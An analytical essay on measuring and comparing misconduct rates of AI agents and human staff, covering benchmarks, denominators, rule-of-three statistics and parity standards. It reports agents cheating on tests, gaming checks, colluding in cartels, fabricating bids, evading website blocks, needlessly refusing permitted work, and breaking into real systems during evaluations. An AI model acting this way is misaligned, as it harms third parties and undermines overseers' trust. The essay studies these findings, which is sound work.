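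The human figures come from small groups, with 176 people across 12 combinations of task and instruction, or about 15 per combination. A rate such as 35.7% probably means 5 people out of 14, and the 2.2% under the copyright reminder would then be one violation among about 45 people. If people's true rate were 10.8%, the same as Claude's, a group of that size would still have one violation or none about 4% of the time. People given the reminder therefore probably commit violations less often than the best models, but this is not certain. The result for people told not to worry is more certain, because their rate of 47.6% is far above Claude's 20.7% even for a group this small.

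*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment that seems to show the opposite. People gave instructions to either a human or a machine agent, and the machines were far more likely to carry out fully unethical ones. Explicit prohibitions reduced the machines' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The two findings may be compatible, because "Don't worry about copyright" sounds like permission, which many people will accept, while they may hesitate to follow an order to cheat, which is plainly dishonest. If so, we can't say in general whether people or machines are more willing to follow a bad instruction.

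### Asking people and agents to copy websites

In *SCRAPEBENCH*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) asked six agents to scrape, or automatically copy, the front pages of 1,895 popular websites. Of these, 1,626 prohibited scraping, either in their terms of service or in robots.txt, a file that lists which pages automated visitors may open. The other 269 had no such rule, so the experiment could detect two kinds of failure: scraping a website that prohibits it, and needlessly refusing to scrape one that doesn't.

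The researchers also recruited 180 people in the US through Prolific. Each saw 15 websites and decided whether to press a button to scrape each one. Compliance below means declining to scrape a website that prohibits scraping.

| Instruction | Agents' compliance | People's compliance | People's needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | near 0% for five agents, 11% for Grok 4.2 | 48.9% | 38.9% |
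| Links to the website's rules | 4.7% to 41.5% | 57.3% | 42.8% |
| Strong legal warning | 13.8% to 85.9% | 65.1% | 45.8% |

The paper's abstract describes people's compliance as comparable to that of AI agents, which is hard to reconcile with the first two rows. People complied far more often than five of the six agents under the neutral instruction, and more often than all six when given only links to the rules. This gap is the largest difference in the study, and it isn't apparent from the abstract. The abstract's description fits only the strong legal warning, under which the agents averaged about 61% compliance and people 65%.

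However, the 48.9% makes people look more law-abiding than they were. They also refused 38.9% of the websites that allowed scraping, so much of their compliance may have come from a general reluctance to press the button. A person who refused four requests in ten at random would comply 40% of the time without knowing a single rule. To see how well somebody tells the two kinds of website apart, we can subtract:

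discrimination = compliance − needless refusal.

For people, this gives 10 percentage points under the neutral instruction, 15 with links and 19 with the legal warning. The agents' scores under the neutral instruction could not exceed their compliance rates, so five of them were near zero. People still did better, but they led those five agents by about 10 points instead of almost 50.

Agents did much better when their instructions included the rules. Discrimination is the rate of compliance at prohibited websites minus the rate of needless refusal at the others. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to comply with the rules but look them up itself, its discrimination was 24 points (40.1% minus 16.4%). When its instructions also included the full text of the rules, its discrimination rose to 76 points (82.4% minus 6.7%). When the user told it to ignore the rules, it refused nearly everything, complying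 at 99.7% of the prohibited websites and needlessly refusing at 98.5% of the others, so its discrimination was about 1 point. An employer who measured only violations would rate the agent highest in this last case, even though it did almost no work.

The tests for people and agents also differed in ways that probably favored people under the neutral instruction. The agents were told to scrape and had to decide on their own to refuse. People saw "Scrape this site" and "Do not scrape" side by side, which presents refusal as a normal answer. Under the strong legal warning, the test probably favored the agents, because they received the text of the rules while people had to click to read it. People opened the terms of service before only 57.8% of their decisions about prohibited websites.

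Two buttons also can't cover everything an agent might do. GPT-5.2 fetched pages from 409 websites through outside services that read pages on a visitor's behalf, sometimes after the website had blocked it. We don't know how many people would have done the same, because they had no way to try it in the test.

Many of the agents' violations look like misreadings. In a sample of 1,260 violations, the agents gave a reason in 535. In almost 70% of those, the agent had read robots.txt, found no restriction and disregarded the terms of service. In another 18.5%, it misread the terms as allowing scraping. Relying on robots.txt is a natural mistake, since 1,024 of the 1,626 websites that prohibited scraping did so only in their terms. It is still a violation, but an employer could probably make it less common by telling the agent which document to read.

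The people's results are also less precise than the number of decisions suggests. Each group made 450 decisions, but one person's 15 answers tend to resemble each other, so the 450 decisions about prohibited websites contain about as much information as 80 independent ones. This gives the 48.9% a margin of error of roughly 11 points. The gap between people and most agents under the neutral instruction remains clear even with this margin. The evidence that people's compliance rose from 49% to 65% is weaker than Imperial and colleagues' significance test suggests, because that test treats all decisions as independent.

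### What studies without people can show

The most alarming figures come from studies that tested no people. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on ten kinds of task and found overall cheating rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 47%.

Most of these tasks include a planted clue that leads to a forbidden shortcut. In one, the agent has to design a protein so that a manager can assess its abilities, and an old log file reveals where a colleague's successful designs are. Claude Opus 5 submitted seven designs, and the checking software rejected them all. The agent then found the colleague's file, wrote that it shouldn't look at the file or copy it, and opened it in the next step. This is a very clear case of misconduct by the test used for "knowingly".

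Such rates are useful for comparing agents with each other and finding what changes their behavior. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions cut GPT-6 Astra's overall cheating rate from 47% to 3%, but lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 75% to 59%. The software around a model can matter as much. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of cases with its developer's own software and in 97% with a general-purpose alternative.

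These tests can't show that AI is worse than staff, because nobody knows how often people would cheat on the same tasks. The protein checker accepts only copies of planted designs, so honest work never passes, however good. After seven rejections, a scientist hoping for promotion might well open a colleague's file too. Some other tasks hardly have a human equivalent. In one, the agent must find the two prime factors of a number of about 16 digits without using code, and most people would give up.

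Field rates cannot fill the gap either. Each year, 0.60% of financial advisers have a new misconduct disclosure, but that figure measures detected cases per person, whereas CheatBench counts attempts per planted opportunity. If, hypothetically, only one ordinary task in 1,000 offered a similar temptation, an agent that cheated in 47% of those cases would cheat in about one task in 2,100.

The same problem affects a study by Eugene Soltes and Harvard doctoral student Harper Jung. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, they had 20 models run a simulated vending machine business for a year. Each agent started with $500 and had to find suppliers, set prices and deal with complaints. Soltes and Jung told the agents to maximize profit and neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct.

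Agents invented company policies to avoid paying refunds and agreed on prices with competitors. Three of them formed a cartel, which broke up when one found another undercutting the agreed prices. The simulation also charged agents for the time they spent thinking, and some began dismissing refund requests without reading them. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, fabricated supplier bids in a similar simulation while reaching a record average balance of $11,182.

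These findings concern what agents will do when profit is the only stated goal. The Gazette describes kinds of misconduct but doesn't give rates, and Soltes says that the agents reproduce shortsighted behavior we associate with people. He also compares the best models' negotiating to that of a top MBA student, so an obvious next experiment would be to have business students run the same vending machine with the same $500, the same rivals and a similar charge for their time. If half of them also joined a cartel, the agents' conduct would seem less unusual by human standards.

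In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) told AI purchasing agents that environmental regulation required certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier every time. When the instructions also mentioned a small fine that was unlikely to be imposed, it did so only 34% of the time. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a well-known study in which parents collected their children from daycare late more often after the daycare introduced a fine, apparently because they saw the fine as a price. That similarity doesn't establish how many human buyers would have chosen the cheap supplier.

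It makes little sense to ask whether a model cheats more often than people do if a better instruction can stop the cheating, so these studies are sometimes best used to find that instruction first. In Ozer and Nti's contradictory programming tasks, three models originally cheated in 65 to 86% of runs, while two Claude models never did. The researchers then added one sentence saying that the specification takes priority over the tests, and none of the seven models they tried cheated in any of 280 runs.

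### From paid participants to employees

The people in Copyright-Bench and ScrapeBench were doing a short online task and had no job to lose, which could bias the results in either direction. A professional designer knows that stock photographs need a license and may be disciplined for using one unlicensed, so she would probably violate copyright less often than the participants did. In ScrapeBench, however, people faced no penalty for refusing. An employee's manager would soon object if she refused four in ten permitted requests, and the pressure to be useful might also make her scrape more of the prohibited websites.

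Both experiments also created far more opportunities to break rules than most jobs do. Half the pictures were protected, and 86% of the websites prohibited scraping. Researchers have a good reason for this, since the 2,700 decisions ScrapeBench collected from people would probably have included only one or two violations if they had misbehaved as rarely as the payments clerks in our example, 5 times in 10,000. But rates from such tests can't be used as estimates of rates at work, and the ranking of people and agents may change too, as it did when Hui and colleagues changed a sentence. The experiments also didn't cover social influence. Each agent worked alone, but *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that agents become more likely to cheat after seeing that somebody got away with it.

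The AI results go out of date quickly. Copyright-Bench tested models available in December 2025, and newer models have since superseded the leading ones tested in both experiments. It is hard to predict how the newer models would do. On a matched set of tasks, Phan and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than several later models, partly because they found fewer of the planted clues. But Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in about 11% of cases, averaged over nine kinds of task, compared with about 49% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.

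Human results should stay useful longer than results for any one AI model. Once researchers have tested enough people on a fixed set of tasks, they can compare each new model with those people by giving it the same tasks, at least until AI tools change how people do the work. An employer can do the same on a small scale by keeping a batch of invoices that her clerks processed and testing each new version of the agent on it.

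## How the choice of unit changes the comparison

When the employer tests the agent on a batch of invoices, she gets a rate per payment, but most records of human misconduct give a rate per employee per year. To compare the agent with her clerks, she has to convert one rate into the other, and the result of the comparison can depend on how she does it.

This invented example counts only serious misconduct, such as knowingly paying a false invoice, so its rates are far lower than those in the earlier examples. A company has fifty clerks, who each handle 10,000 payments a year. They commit one act of misconduct per 100 worker-years, or one per million payments. An AI agent commits one per 4 million payments, and each running copy handles a million payments a year.

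The agent commits a quarter as many acts of misconduct per payment as the clerks do. The ratio is the same per *output-equivalent worker-year*, the amount of AI work equal to what one employee produces in a year. Here that is 10,000 payments, so the agent commits one act per 400 output-equivalent worker-years. But per *instance-year*, which is one copy running for a year, the agent commits 0.25 acts, 25 times the 0.01 that a clerk commits in a year.

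These figures all describe the same conduct. They differ because one copy does the work of 100 clerks:

ratio per unit = ratio per payment × (AI payments per unit ÷ human payments per unit),

where each ratio is the AI's rate divided by the human rate. For the instance-year, this is ¼ × (1,000,000 ÷ 10,000) = 25. So the unit matters only if the agent and the clerks get through different amounts of work in it, but then it can reverse the result.

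The table adds two more units. It assumes that a clerk works 2,000 hours a year while a copy of the agent runs day and night, and that a clerk takes 5 recorded actions per payment while the agent takes 40.

| Unit | Clerks: one act per | AI: one act per | AI compared with clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded action | 5 million | 160 million | 32 times better |
| Payment | 1 million | 4 million | 4 times better |
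| Output-equivalent worker-year | 100 | 400 | 4 times better |
| Hour | 200,000 | 35,000 | 5.7 times worse |
| Worker-year or instance-year | 100 | 4 | 25 times worse |

Comparing rates per payment shows whether people or the agent would commit less misconduct while paying the same invoices. The output-equivalent rate expresses the same comparison in terms of jobs. If the agent takes over all 500,000 of the company's payments and their number doesn't grow, the employer should expect one act of misconduct every eight years instead of one every two.

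The instance-year is useful to someone who supervises a single copy. That person should expect an incident about every four years, whereas the manager of a single clerk would wait a century on average. This unit helps in deciding how closely to watch each copy, but it is a poor basis for judging the agent's conduct because it makes an agent look worse simply for working faster.

### What speaks for each unit, and how to game it

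Software can count an agent's **actions** automatically, and because an action is the smallest step that can break a rule, several violations are never counted as one. But employers don't log their clerks' actions in the same way, and the developer decides how finely to divide the agent's work. If an update makes the agent read each invoice line by line, it might take 80 actions per payment instead of 40. Its violation rate per action would then halve, making it look 64 times better than the clerks, even though it pays just as many false invoices. A rate per action is probably safe only for comparing agents that run in the same software and work in the same way.

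A **task** is closer to how managers hand out work, but a task can be one invoice or a whole day's invoices. Rabanser and colleagues measure the share of tasks that contain no violation, and where a task contains several, they score the worst one. This works on a benchmark, where every agent gets the same tasks, but in an office a vendor can manipulate the results by choosing the task size. Suppose an agent breaks a minor rule in one payment in 100. If each payment is a task, 1% of tasks contain a violation, but if a task is a batch of 500 payments, more than 99% do. A vendor can therefore get a low rate per task by making tasks small, or a low count of incidents by making them large, because twenty violations in one batch count as one bad task.

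The **hour** is a suitable unit when the danger lasts as long as the machine is running. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which makes sense because passengers are at risk for as long as the aircraft is in the air. An agent that pays invoices can pay a false one only when it has invoices to process. Its vendor could therefore halve its hourly error rate by running it at half speed, or lower the average across copies by leaving spare ones idle.

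**Worker-years** have the advantage that much of the human data uses them, including the figures for financial advisers and for the large companies that Soltes studied. But they can hide differences in how long each person was observed. The same problem arises in drug research, where *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends one probability calculation when the denominator is patients and another when it is patient-years. A thousand patients followed for a month and 83 followed for a year add up to about the same number of patient-years, but only the smaller group could reveal a side effect that takes six months to appear. Similarly, observing a hundred newly hired clerks for one year would miss any who begin to steal in their fifth year.

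AI has no natural equivalent of one worker. A vendor could replace one fast copy of an agent with 100 slow ones, each handling 10,000 payments a year. The company would have as many false payments as before, but the rate per instance-year would fall from 0.25 to 0.0025, or from 25 times a clerk's rate to a quarter of it.

A unit of **output** is usually the most natural choice because it is what the employer pays for. Here a payment is such a unit, but payments can be split. A clerk who divides a large invoice into two payments to stay under the approval limit breaks a rule and also adds a payment to the denominator. Counting settled invoices instead avoids this inflation. Output is much harder to count for someone who writes reports or software, and a rate per page or per line of code would reward padding.

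The remaining option is to measure misbehavior per **opportunity to misbehave**. Suppose that one in 100 of the clerks' payments offers a real chance to cheat, perhaps because nobody else will check the supplier. As a precaution, the employer has given the agent only routine invoices, of which one in 1,000 offers such a chance. The clerks then misbehave once per 10,000 opportunities and the agent once per 4,000. The agent is four times better per payment but 2.5 times worse per opportunity, so if the employer gives it the clerks' mix of invoices, she should expect it to do worse than they did.

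This makes the opportunity the best unit for comparing how people and agents respond to the same temptation. It is also the hardest to count, because someone has to decide what qualifies. A vendor can lower the rate by including cases where hardly anyone would have cheated. Agents also create some of their own opportunities. If one agent searches through colleagues' files and another doesn't, the first will find more passwords. A rate of misuse per password found leaves out the searching, which may be the worse behavior.

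For payments, the employer would probably do best with a rate per settled invoice, calculated separately for routine and risky invoices. She should choose this unit before she sees any results, because with half a dozen available, anyone who chooses afterwards can usually find one that favors either the agent or the clerks.

### One fatal failure in ten billion decisions

A well-known estimate of human reliability depends heavily on a unit that nobody has measured. *Humans are very reliable agents*, a 2022 post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that AI has a long way to go to match people at avoiding disasters. It starts from roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven in the US and assumes that a driver makes 100 decisions per mile:

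100 million miles × 100 decisions per mile = 10 billion decisions per death.

The post compares this with text-generating models that failed roughly once in 33,000 outputs (about 99.997% reliability) and concludes that drivers are about five orders of magnitude more reliable.

The figure for deaths is still accurate. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) reports an estimated 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025. The figure of 100 decisions per mile is an assumption. One commenter objected that drivers don't make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile. The commenter wrote that they make many more decisions than that and can correct most of the wrong ones with another decision.

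Both halves of this objection seem right. Research published by the Volpe Center, part of the US transportation department, found that drivers normally make many small corrections with the accelerator, sometimes several per second. At 30 miles per hour a mile takes two minutes, so three corrections a second would come to 360 per mile, and the post's method would give one death per 36 billion decisions. Counting only one serious decision per mile would give one death per 100 million decisions, a rate 360 times higher for the same driving.

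Whether errors can be corrected affects the comparison even more. Another commenter recalled reading that pilots make about one error every six minutes but have time to notice and fix it. The post puts pilots' fatal failure rate at about one per billion chances, assuming each flight offers 100 chances to crash. If a flight lasts two hours, an error every six minutes would mean 20 errors per flight, or one for every five of those chances. The six-minute figure is secondhand and may be well off, but no plausible revision would close the gap between one in five and one in a billion. The post counts only deaths for humans but all failures for a text model, which accounts for part of the five-orders-of-magnitude difference it reports.

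Other people also deserve some of the credit. Commenters pointed out that engineers have spent a century designing roads and vehicles that limit the harm from mistakes, and institutions add further safeguards. One argued that ordinary jobs have evolved around the mistakes people tend to make. If so, an agent that errs as often as a clerk but in different ways may cause more harm. For example, a bank's warning about duplicate payments will stop a clerk from paying the same invoice twice, but it won't stop an agent that misreads the currency.

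An accounts clerk who types the wrong amount and corrects it before sending the payment leaves no record, while an agent that does the same leaves one in its log. The employer has to count their errors at the same point, and the most practical point is probably when the money leaves the account.

Another estimate in the post depends heavily on a guess about news coverage. It combines one news story a year about a McDonald's employee shouting slurs at a customer, 70 million customers a day, and a guess that a tenth of such incidents reach the news to get one incident per 2.5 billion customers. If only one incident in 1,000 reached the news, the rate would be one per 25 million. The post warns that its numbers are rough but insists that people come out many orders of magnitude ahead however one does the calculation.

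The method is harder still to apply to misconduct. When a commenter objected that the post's figures for gun accidents leave out murders and suicides, the reply was that intentional murder resembles misalignment rather than error. Dividing a driver's errors by miles driven makes some sense, because she has to steer throughout every mile. But few of a clerk's 10,000 payments involve any thought of stealing, so dividing her thefts by all of them is a poor measure of how she behaves when tempted.

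Comparing human and automated driving doesn't require counting decisions, because both can be measured in miles. Waymo used miles to compare its cars with human drivers.

### How many clean payments it takes

An employer may see no misconduct at all during a trial. What this proves depends on the number of payments. If the agent's true rate is p per payment, the chance that n payments contain no misconduct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

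(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

By the *rule of three*, n trials without an incident give 95% confidence that the incident rate is below about 3/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact version for side effects in small medical trials. The approximation is good except for very small samples. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, 20 trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 13.9%, and 50 trials with a rate as high as 5.8%. The approximation gives 15% and 6%.

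The employer therefore needs the agent to make 3 million payments without misconduct to show that it is no worse than the clerks, who commit misconduct once per million payments. Her company makes 500,000 payments a year, so this would take six years. By the same arithmetic, a driverless fleet needs to drive roughly 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers.

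The unit also affects how much evidence the employer needs. To show that one instance commits no more misconduct in a year than one clerk does, the employer would need 300 instance-years, or 300 million payments, without misconduct. The agent in the example would fail that test, since it commits one act of misconduct every four instance-years.

An agent that causes one incident per 4 million payments would often fail the easier test too, since its chance of getting through 3 million without an incident is e^(−0.75), or 47%. An employer who insists on a clean record would therefore reject an agent that is four times better than her clerks more than half the time. She can avoid this by running a longer trial and allowing some incidents. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests software that controls simulated robots, reports that showing with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% takes 45 trials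 with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. For payments at 95% confidence, one incident raises the requirement from 3 million to about 4.7 million, and two raise it to 6.3 million. To give the agent a 95% chance of passing, the employer would need to allow up to five incidents in about 10.5 million payments, which is 21 years of her company's payments.

She could shorten the wait by pooling records with other companies or by running the agent on old invoices. Running it six times on last year's 500,000 invoices gives 3 million payments, but much less information than running it once on 3 million different invoices, because an agent that handles an invoice properly once will probably handle the same invoice properly again. *Physical AI* makes the same point about robot trials that share an operator or a setup.

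The rule also assumes that she fixes the number of payments in advance. If she restarts the count after every incident and waits for 3 million clean payments in a row, a bad agent will eventually pass. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses the rule to decide how many conversations an AI agent's developers should collect. If they can accept that 2% of future conversations will lead to a situation the agent hasn't met, they can stop after 150 conversations without a new situation. But they have to restart the count when the mix of tasks changes. They should presumably also restart it when the underlying model changes, and few companies will use one model for six years.

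A limit also differs from an estimate. After 3,000 clean payments, the rule gives a limit of one act per 1,000 payments, which is 1,000 times the clerks' rate. The limit is that high because the employer's trial was short, and she has no evidence that the agent is bad. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a similar problem in medicine, where regulators have companies use the rule to assign a frequency to some side effects that never appeared in trials. This can make those side effects look more common than they are.

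A payment counted as clean may still have a problem that nobody found. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a medical trial that found no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

The clerks' rate is uncertain for the same reasons. Ten years of records for fifty clerks would contain about five acts of misconduct. With so few, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 430,000 payments to one per 3 million, even if the company had detected every case. If it were one per 3 million, showing that the agent is no worse would take 9 million payments without misconduct.

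There is a further difficulty if misconduct takes several steps. Suppose that to divert money the agent would have to get hold of a colleague's password and then change a supplier's bank details. The employer might test each step separately and see no successes. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show that what such a record proves depends on whether a failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning. With k steps, a small chance p of success at each, and B attempts in all, the chance of completing the whole sequence is roughly

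- B × pᵏ if every failure erases all progress, and
- (B × p)ᵏ ÷ k! if the agent keeps the steps it has completed.

If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each of two steps and makes 100 attempts, its chance of completing both is about 1 in 10,000 if failures erase its progress and about 1 in 200 if they don't. An agent that has stolen a password usually still has it the next day, so the larger figure is often the relevant one. In another of the paper's examples, an agent fails ten tests at each of four steps. The evaluator can then be 97.5% confident that the agent's chance of completing the sequence is at most 1% for up to 169 attempts if failures erase progress, but for only 10 attempts if they don't. Both results assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the test, which the test can't confirm.

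A low rate per attempt can be misleading if the agent gets many attempts. An employer needs to decide whether to measure the rate per attempt or over the whole period in which the agent has access.

### The same incidents over different denominators

In Anthropic's 2026 review of its own cybersecurity tests, the denominator changed by a factor of thousands. The incidents involved Claude models gaining unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The tests differed from ordinary work because the models were instructed to attack targets that were supposed to be simulated, and they ran without the safeguards included in released products.

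Anthropic's first count, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), covers 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. A run is one session in which a model works on a test. The review found three incidents across six runs, four of which affected the same organization and were counted as one incident. The rate was therefore about one incident per 47,000 runs, or one in 23,500 if we count the runs involved.

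In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which it had found in August in transcripts that the first scan had missed. We can't divide four by 141,006, because the missed runs belong in the denominator too. After finding the fourth incident, the company searched about 481 million transcripts, including training sessions, the logs of subordinate agents and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

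| What is counted | Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 runs | 141,006 test runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| 3 incidents | 141,006 test runs | 1 in 47,000 |
| 4 incidents | 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 4 incidents | about 481 million transcripts searched | 1 in 120 million |

The lowest rate is about 5,000 times smaller than the highest, although the models' behavior is almost the same in every row. Anthropic had good reason to search so widely, since it was looking for incidents it had missed, but we would learn very little about how Claude behaves by dividing by 481 million. More than 98% of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, and a model without internet access can't break into another organization's systems. A transcript may also be a smaller unit than a run, because the count includes the logs of subordinate agents.

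The numerator depends on the unit as well. The four incidents consisted of seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and one run had about 1,880 actions. Counting every unauthorized action would give a far larger number than four. A clerk who paid herself through a false invoice every month for a year could likewise be counted as having committed one fraud or twelve.

Measuring the rate per opportunity also gives very different numbers. Anthropic later built a simulated test with some of the same features as the incidents and measured how often each model took at least one severely harmful action. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high because the program that ran the test was trying to provoke bad behavior. It also warns that the models may have recognized the simulation.

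Neither 82% nor one in 120 million can be compared with the clerks' rate of one act per million payments. As with the CheatBench cheating rates, we would also need to know how often such opportunities arise on the job. Anthropic considers this behavior unlikely in ordinary use, but says it doesn't know how often the conditions in its simulated test occur there.

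## What to require when AI does far more work than the staff did

The agent that replaced the fifty clerks commits a quarter as much misconduct per payment as they did. But each payment now costs the company almost nothing to process, so within a few years the number of payments rises from 500,000 to 10 million a year. The agent then commits 2.5 acts of misconduct a year, compared with 0.5 for the clerks.

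The general relation is

AI incidents ÷ human incidents = (AI rate ÷ human rate) × k,

where k, the *volume multiplier*, is the number of actions the AI takes divided by the number the staff took. If we treat each payment as one action, k is 20, and ¼ × 20 = 5. An agent causes fewer incidents than the staff did only if it is more than k times better per action.

The result is the same if we count recorded actions instead of payments. The agent takes 40 actions per payment and a clerk takes 5, so the agent is 32 times better than the clerks per action instead of four times better, but k is 160 instead of 20. The agent still causes five times as many incidents.

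Whether the employer should accept this agent depends on which of two rules she applies. Under *per-action parity*, AI may misbehave no more often per action than people do, and the agent passes easily. Under *total parity*, AI may cause no more incidents in total than the human staff did. To pass, the agent could misbehave only once per 20 million payments, which is a fifth of its current rate.

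Total parity also takes much longer to demonstrate than per-action parity. By the rule of three, an agent needs 3 million payments without an incident to show per-action parity, and the company now makes that many in under four months. Showing total parity takes 60 million, or six years of payments. Growth doesn't shorten the six years, because the required rate falls as fast as the number of payments rises. The employer would find out much sooner that this agent falls short of total parity, since it has only about an 8% chance of going a year without an incident.

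### Work taken over and new work

Much depends on where the extra 9.5 million payments come from. Suppose the company now pays invoices for other firms, whose own clerks used to do it and were about as honest as hers. Together, her clerks and theirs committed ten acts of misconduct a year, and the agent commits 2.5. Misconduct has risen fivefold at her company but fallen by three quarters across all the firms. The volume multiplier is 20 for her company and 1 for the whole group.

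Now suppose the agent makes payments that no clerk ever made. The company used to pay each supplier once a month, but the agent pays for each delivery on the day it arrives. The agent's misconduct in these extra payments adds to the total instead of replacing misconduct by clerks.

If the agent takes over T payments from staff and makes N new ones, then

change in incidents = N × AI rate − T × (human rate − AI rate).

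With T at 500,000 and N at 9.5 million, the new payments add about 2.4 acts a year and the agent's lower rate on the old payments removes about 0.4, for a net increase of 2. Because the agent commits these acts at a quarter of the clerks' rate, it can make three new payments for every one it took over before the total exceeds what it was under the clerks.

For new work, a human rate is at best hypothetical. We can ask how often clerks would have misbehaved if the company had hired 950 more of them to settle every delivery, but it would never have hired them. There is also no human total of misbehavior for this work, and total parity in effect treats that missing total as zero.

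### Keeping the same standard per action

The main argument for per-action parity is that more work brings more benefit. If a payment is worth making despite a 1 in 4 million chance of misconduct, the next one probably is too. We already reason this way about people. Shah observed that some employers have a hundred times as many staff as others, and nobody expects them to have as few thefts as the small ones.

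The argument works well when the same party gets the benefit and bears the harm. If the company loses the money whenever the agent pays a false invoice, it can decide for itself how many payments are worth the risk.

Per-action parity works less well when outsiders bear the harm. Suppose a salesperson sends 5,000 emails a year and knowingly makes a false claim about the product in one of every 1,000, or five a year. An AI agent with half her rate that sends 5 million emails a year makes 2,500. The agent meets the standard and the company gets the extra sales, but the false claims go to people who mostly never asked to hear from the company.

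The extra emails are probably also worth less than the original ones, because the salesperson wrote to her 5,000 best prospects, while the agent writes to everybody else as well. Per-action parity would allow the agent to make more false claims in a day than the salesperson made in a year, however little anyone gained from the extra emails.

### Holding the total constant

The argument for total parity starts with the people who are harmed. A supplier who loses money when an agent sends it to a fraudster is no better off if the agent made ten million payments that year instead of half a million. Auditors, courts and insurers also have to deal with the number of cases, whatever the rate. And even if people had come to accept a certain number of cases under human staff, they did not agree to five times as many.

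The problem is that the human total depends on how many staff a company had. In the table, every company uses AI for 10 million payments a year, and all the clerks had the same misconduct rate and workload.

| Clerks before | Their acts of misconduct per year | AI rate that total parity allows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Zero |
| 50 | 0.5 | One per 20 million payments |
| 250 | 2.5 | One per 4 million |
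| 1,000 | 10 | One per million |
| 4,000 | 40 | One per 250,000 |

A new company that never had clerks could not use any agent with a rate above zero. If a company once had 4,000 clerks and has since lost three quarters of its business, it could use an agent with four times the clerks' rate. To prevent that, an employer would have to apply per-action parity as well.

Total parity can also block work that helps nearly everyone. Suppose a radiologist reads 10,000 scans a year and misses a cancer in ten of them. An AI system with a quarter of her miss rate could read 200,000 scans and would miss 50. Total parity would limit it to 40,000 scans, which would prevent 40 errors but leave 160,000 people without a scan and any cancers they had undetected. A missed cancer in someone who would otherwise have had no scan is quite different from a false payment that would otherwise not have happened, but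 each adds one to a count of incidents.

### Air traffic in the 1990s

Aviation faced growing volume long before AI did. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) put the US rate at 0.3 fatal accidents per million departures, a low rate that had been flat for two decades. With more flights every year, a flat rate meant more crashes. Worldwide, airlines had been losing about 1.4 aircraft per million flights for ten years, and according to TR News, expected traffic growth implied nearly one loss a week by 2016. FlightGlobal reported that the 1990s had more fatal accidents and casualties than the 1980s, despite an unusually intense effort to improve safety.

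US commercial flights had six fatal accidents a year in the mid-1990s. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, projected that growing traffic would raise this to about nine a year by 2007 if the accident rate stayed the same.

According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007), the transportation secretary, Federico Peña, had declared a goal of zero accidents. The commission called instead for a fivefold cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years, which experts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA thought achievable. For commercial aviation, this meant lowering the rate from 0.037 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours to 0.007. GAO estimated that the cut would leave two fatal accidents in 2007 instead of nine.

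This was much stricter than total parity with the mid-1990s, which would have allowed six accidents and required a cut of only a third. The prospect of more crashes prompted the target, but its level seems to have been based on what experts believed the industry could achieve.

The size of the improvement depends on the measure. Just before the deadline, the Democrat-Gazette reported that the fatal crash rate had fallen by about 65%. AeroSafety World (2007) reported a 73% fall in the risk of fatal accidents, and FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) reported an 83% fall in the risk of death between 1998 and 2008. All three far exceed the one-third fall that would have kept the number of crashes steady under the forecast growth. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents worldwide on 38.7 million flights in 2025. That is about 0.2 per million, lower than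 the US rate that worried the commission.

Planners treated general aviation, which includes private planes, corporate jets and crop sprayers, differently. They set a target for the number of fatal accidents, which was no more than 350 in 2007. One reason was that flight hours came from a voluntary survey, so nobody had reliable figures for them. Another was that the industry's representatives objected to an 80% cut, saying it was impossible without grounding the fleet.

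GAO thought the limit of 350 was too lenient because general aviation had only 354 fatal accidents in 1999. But the FAA expected flight hours to grow by about 19% by 2007, so staying within the limit would have required a fatal accident rate about 17% lower. An employer who can't reliably count her agent's actions could also set a fixed limit on the number of incidents, which would automatically become stricter as the agent did more.

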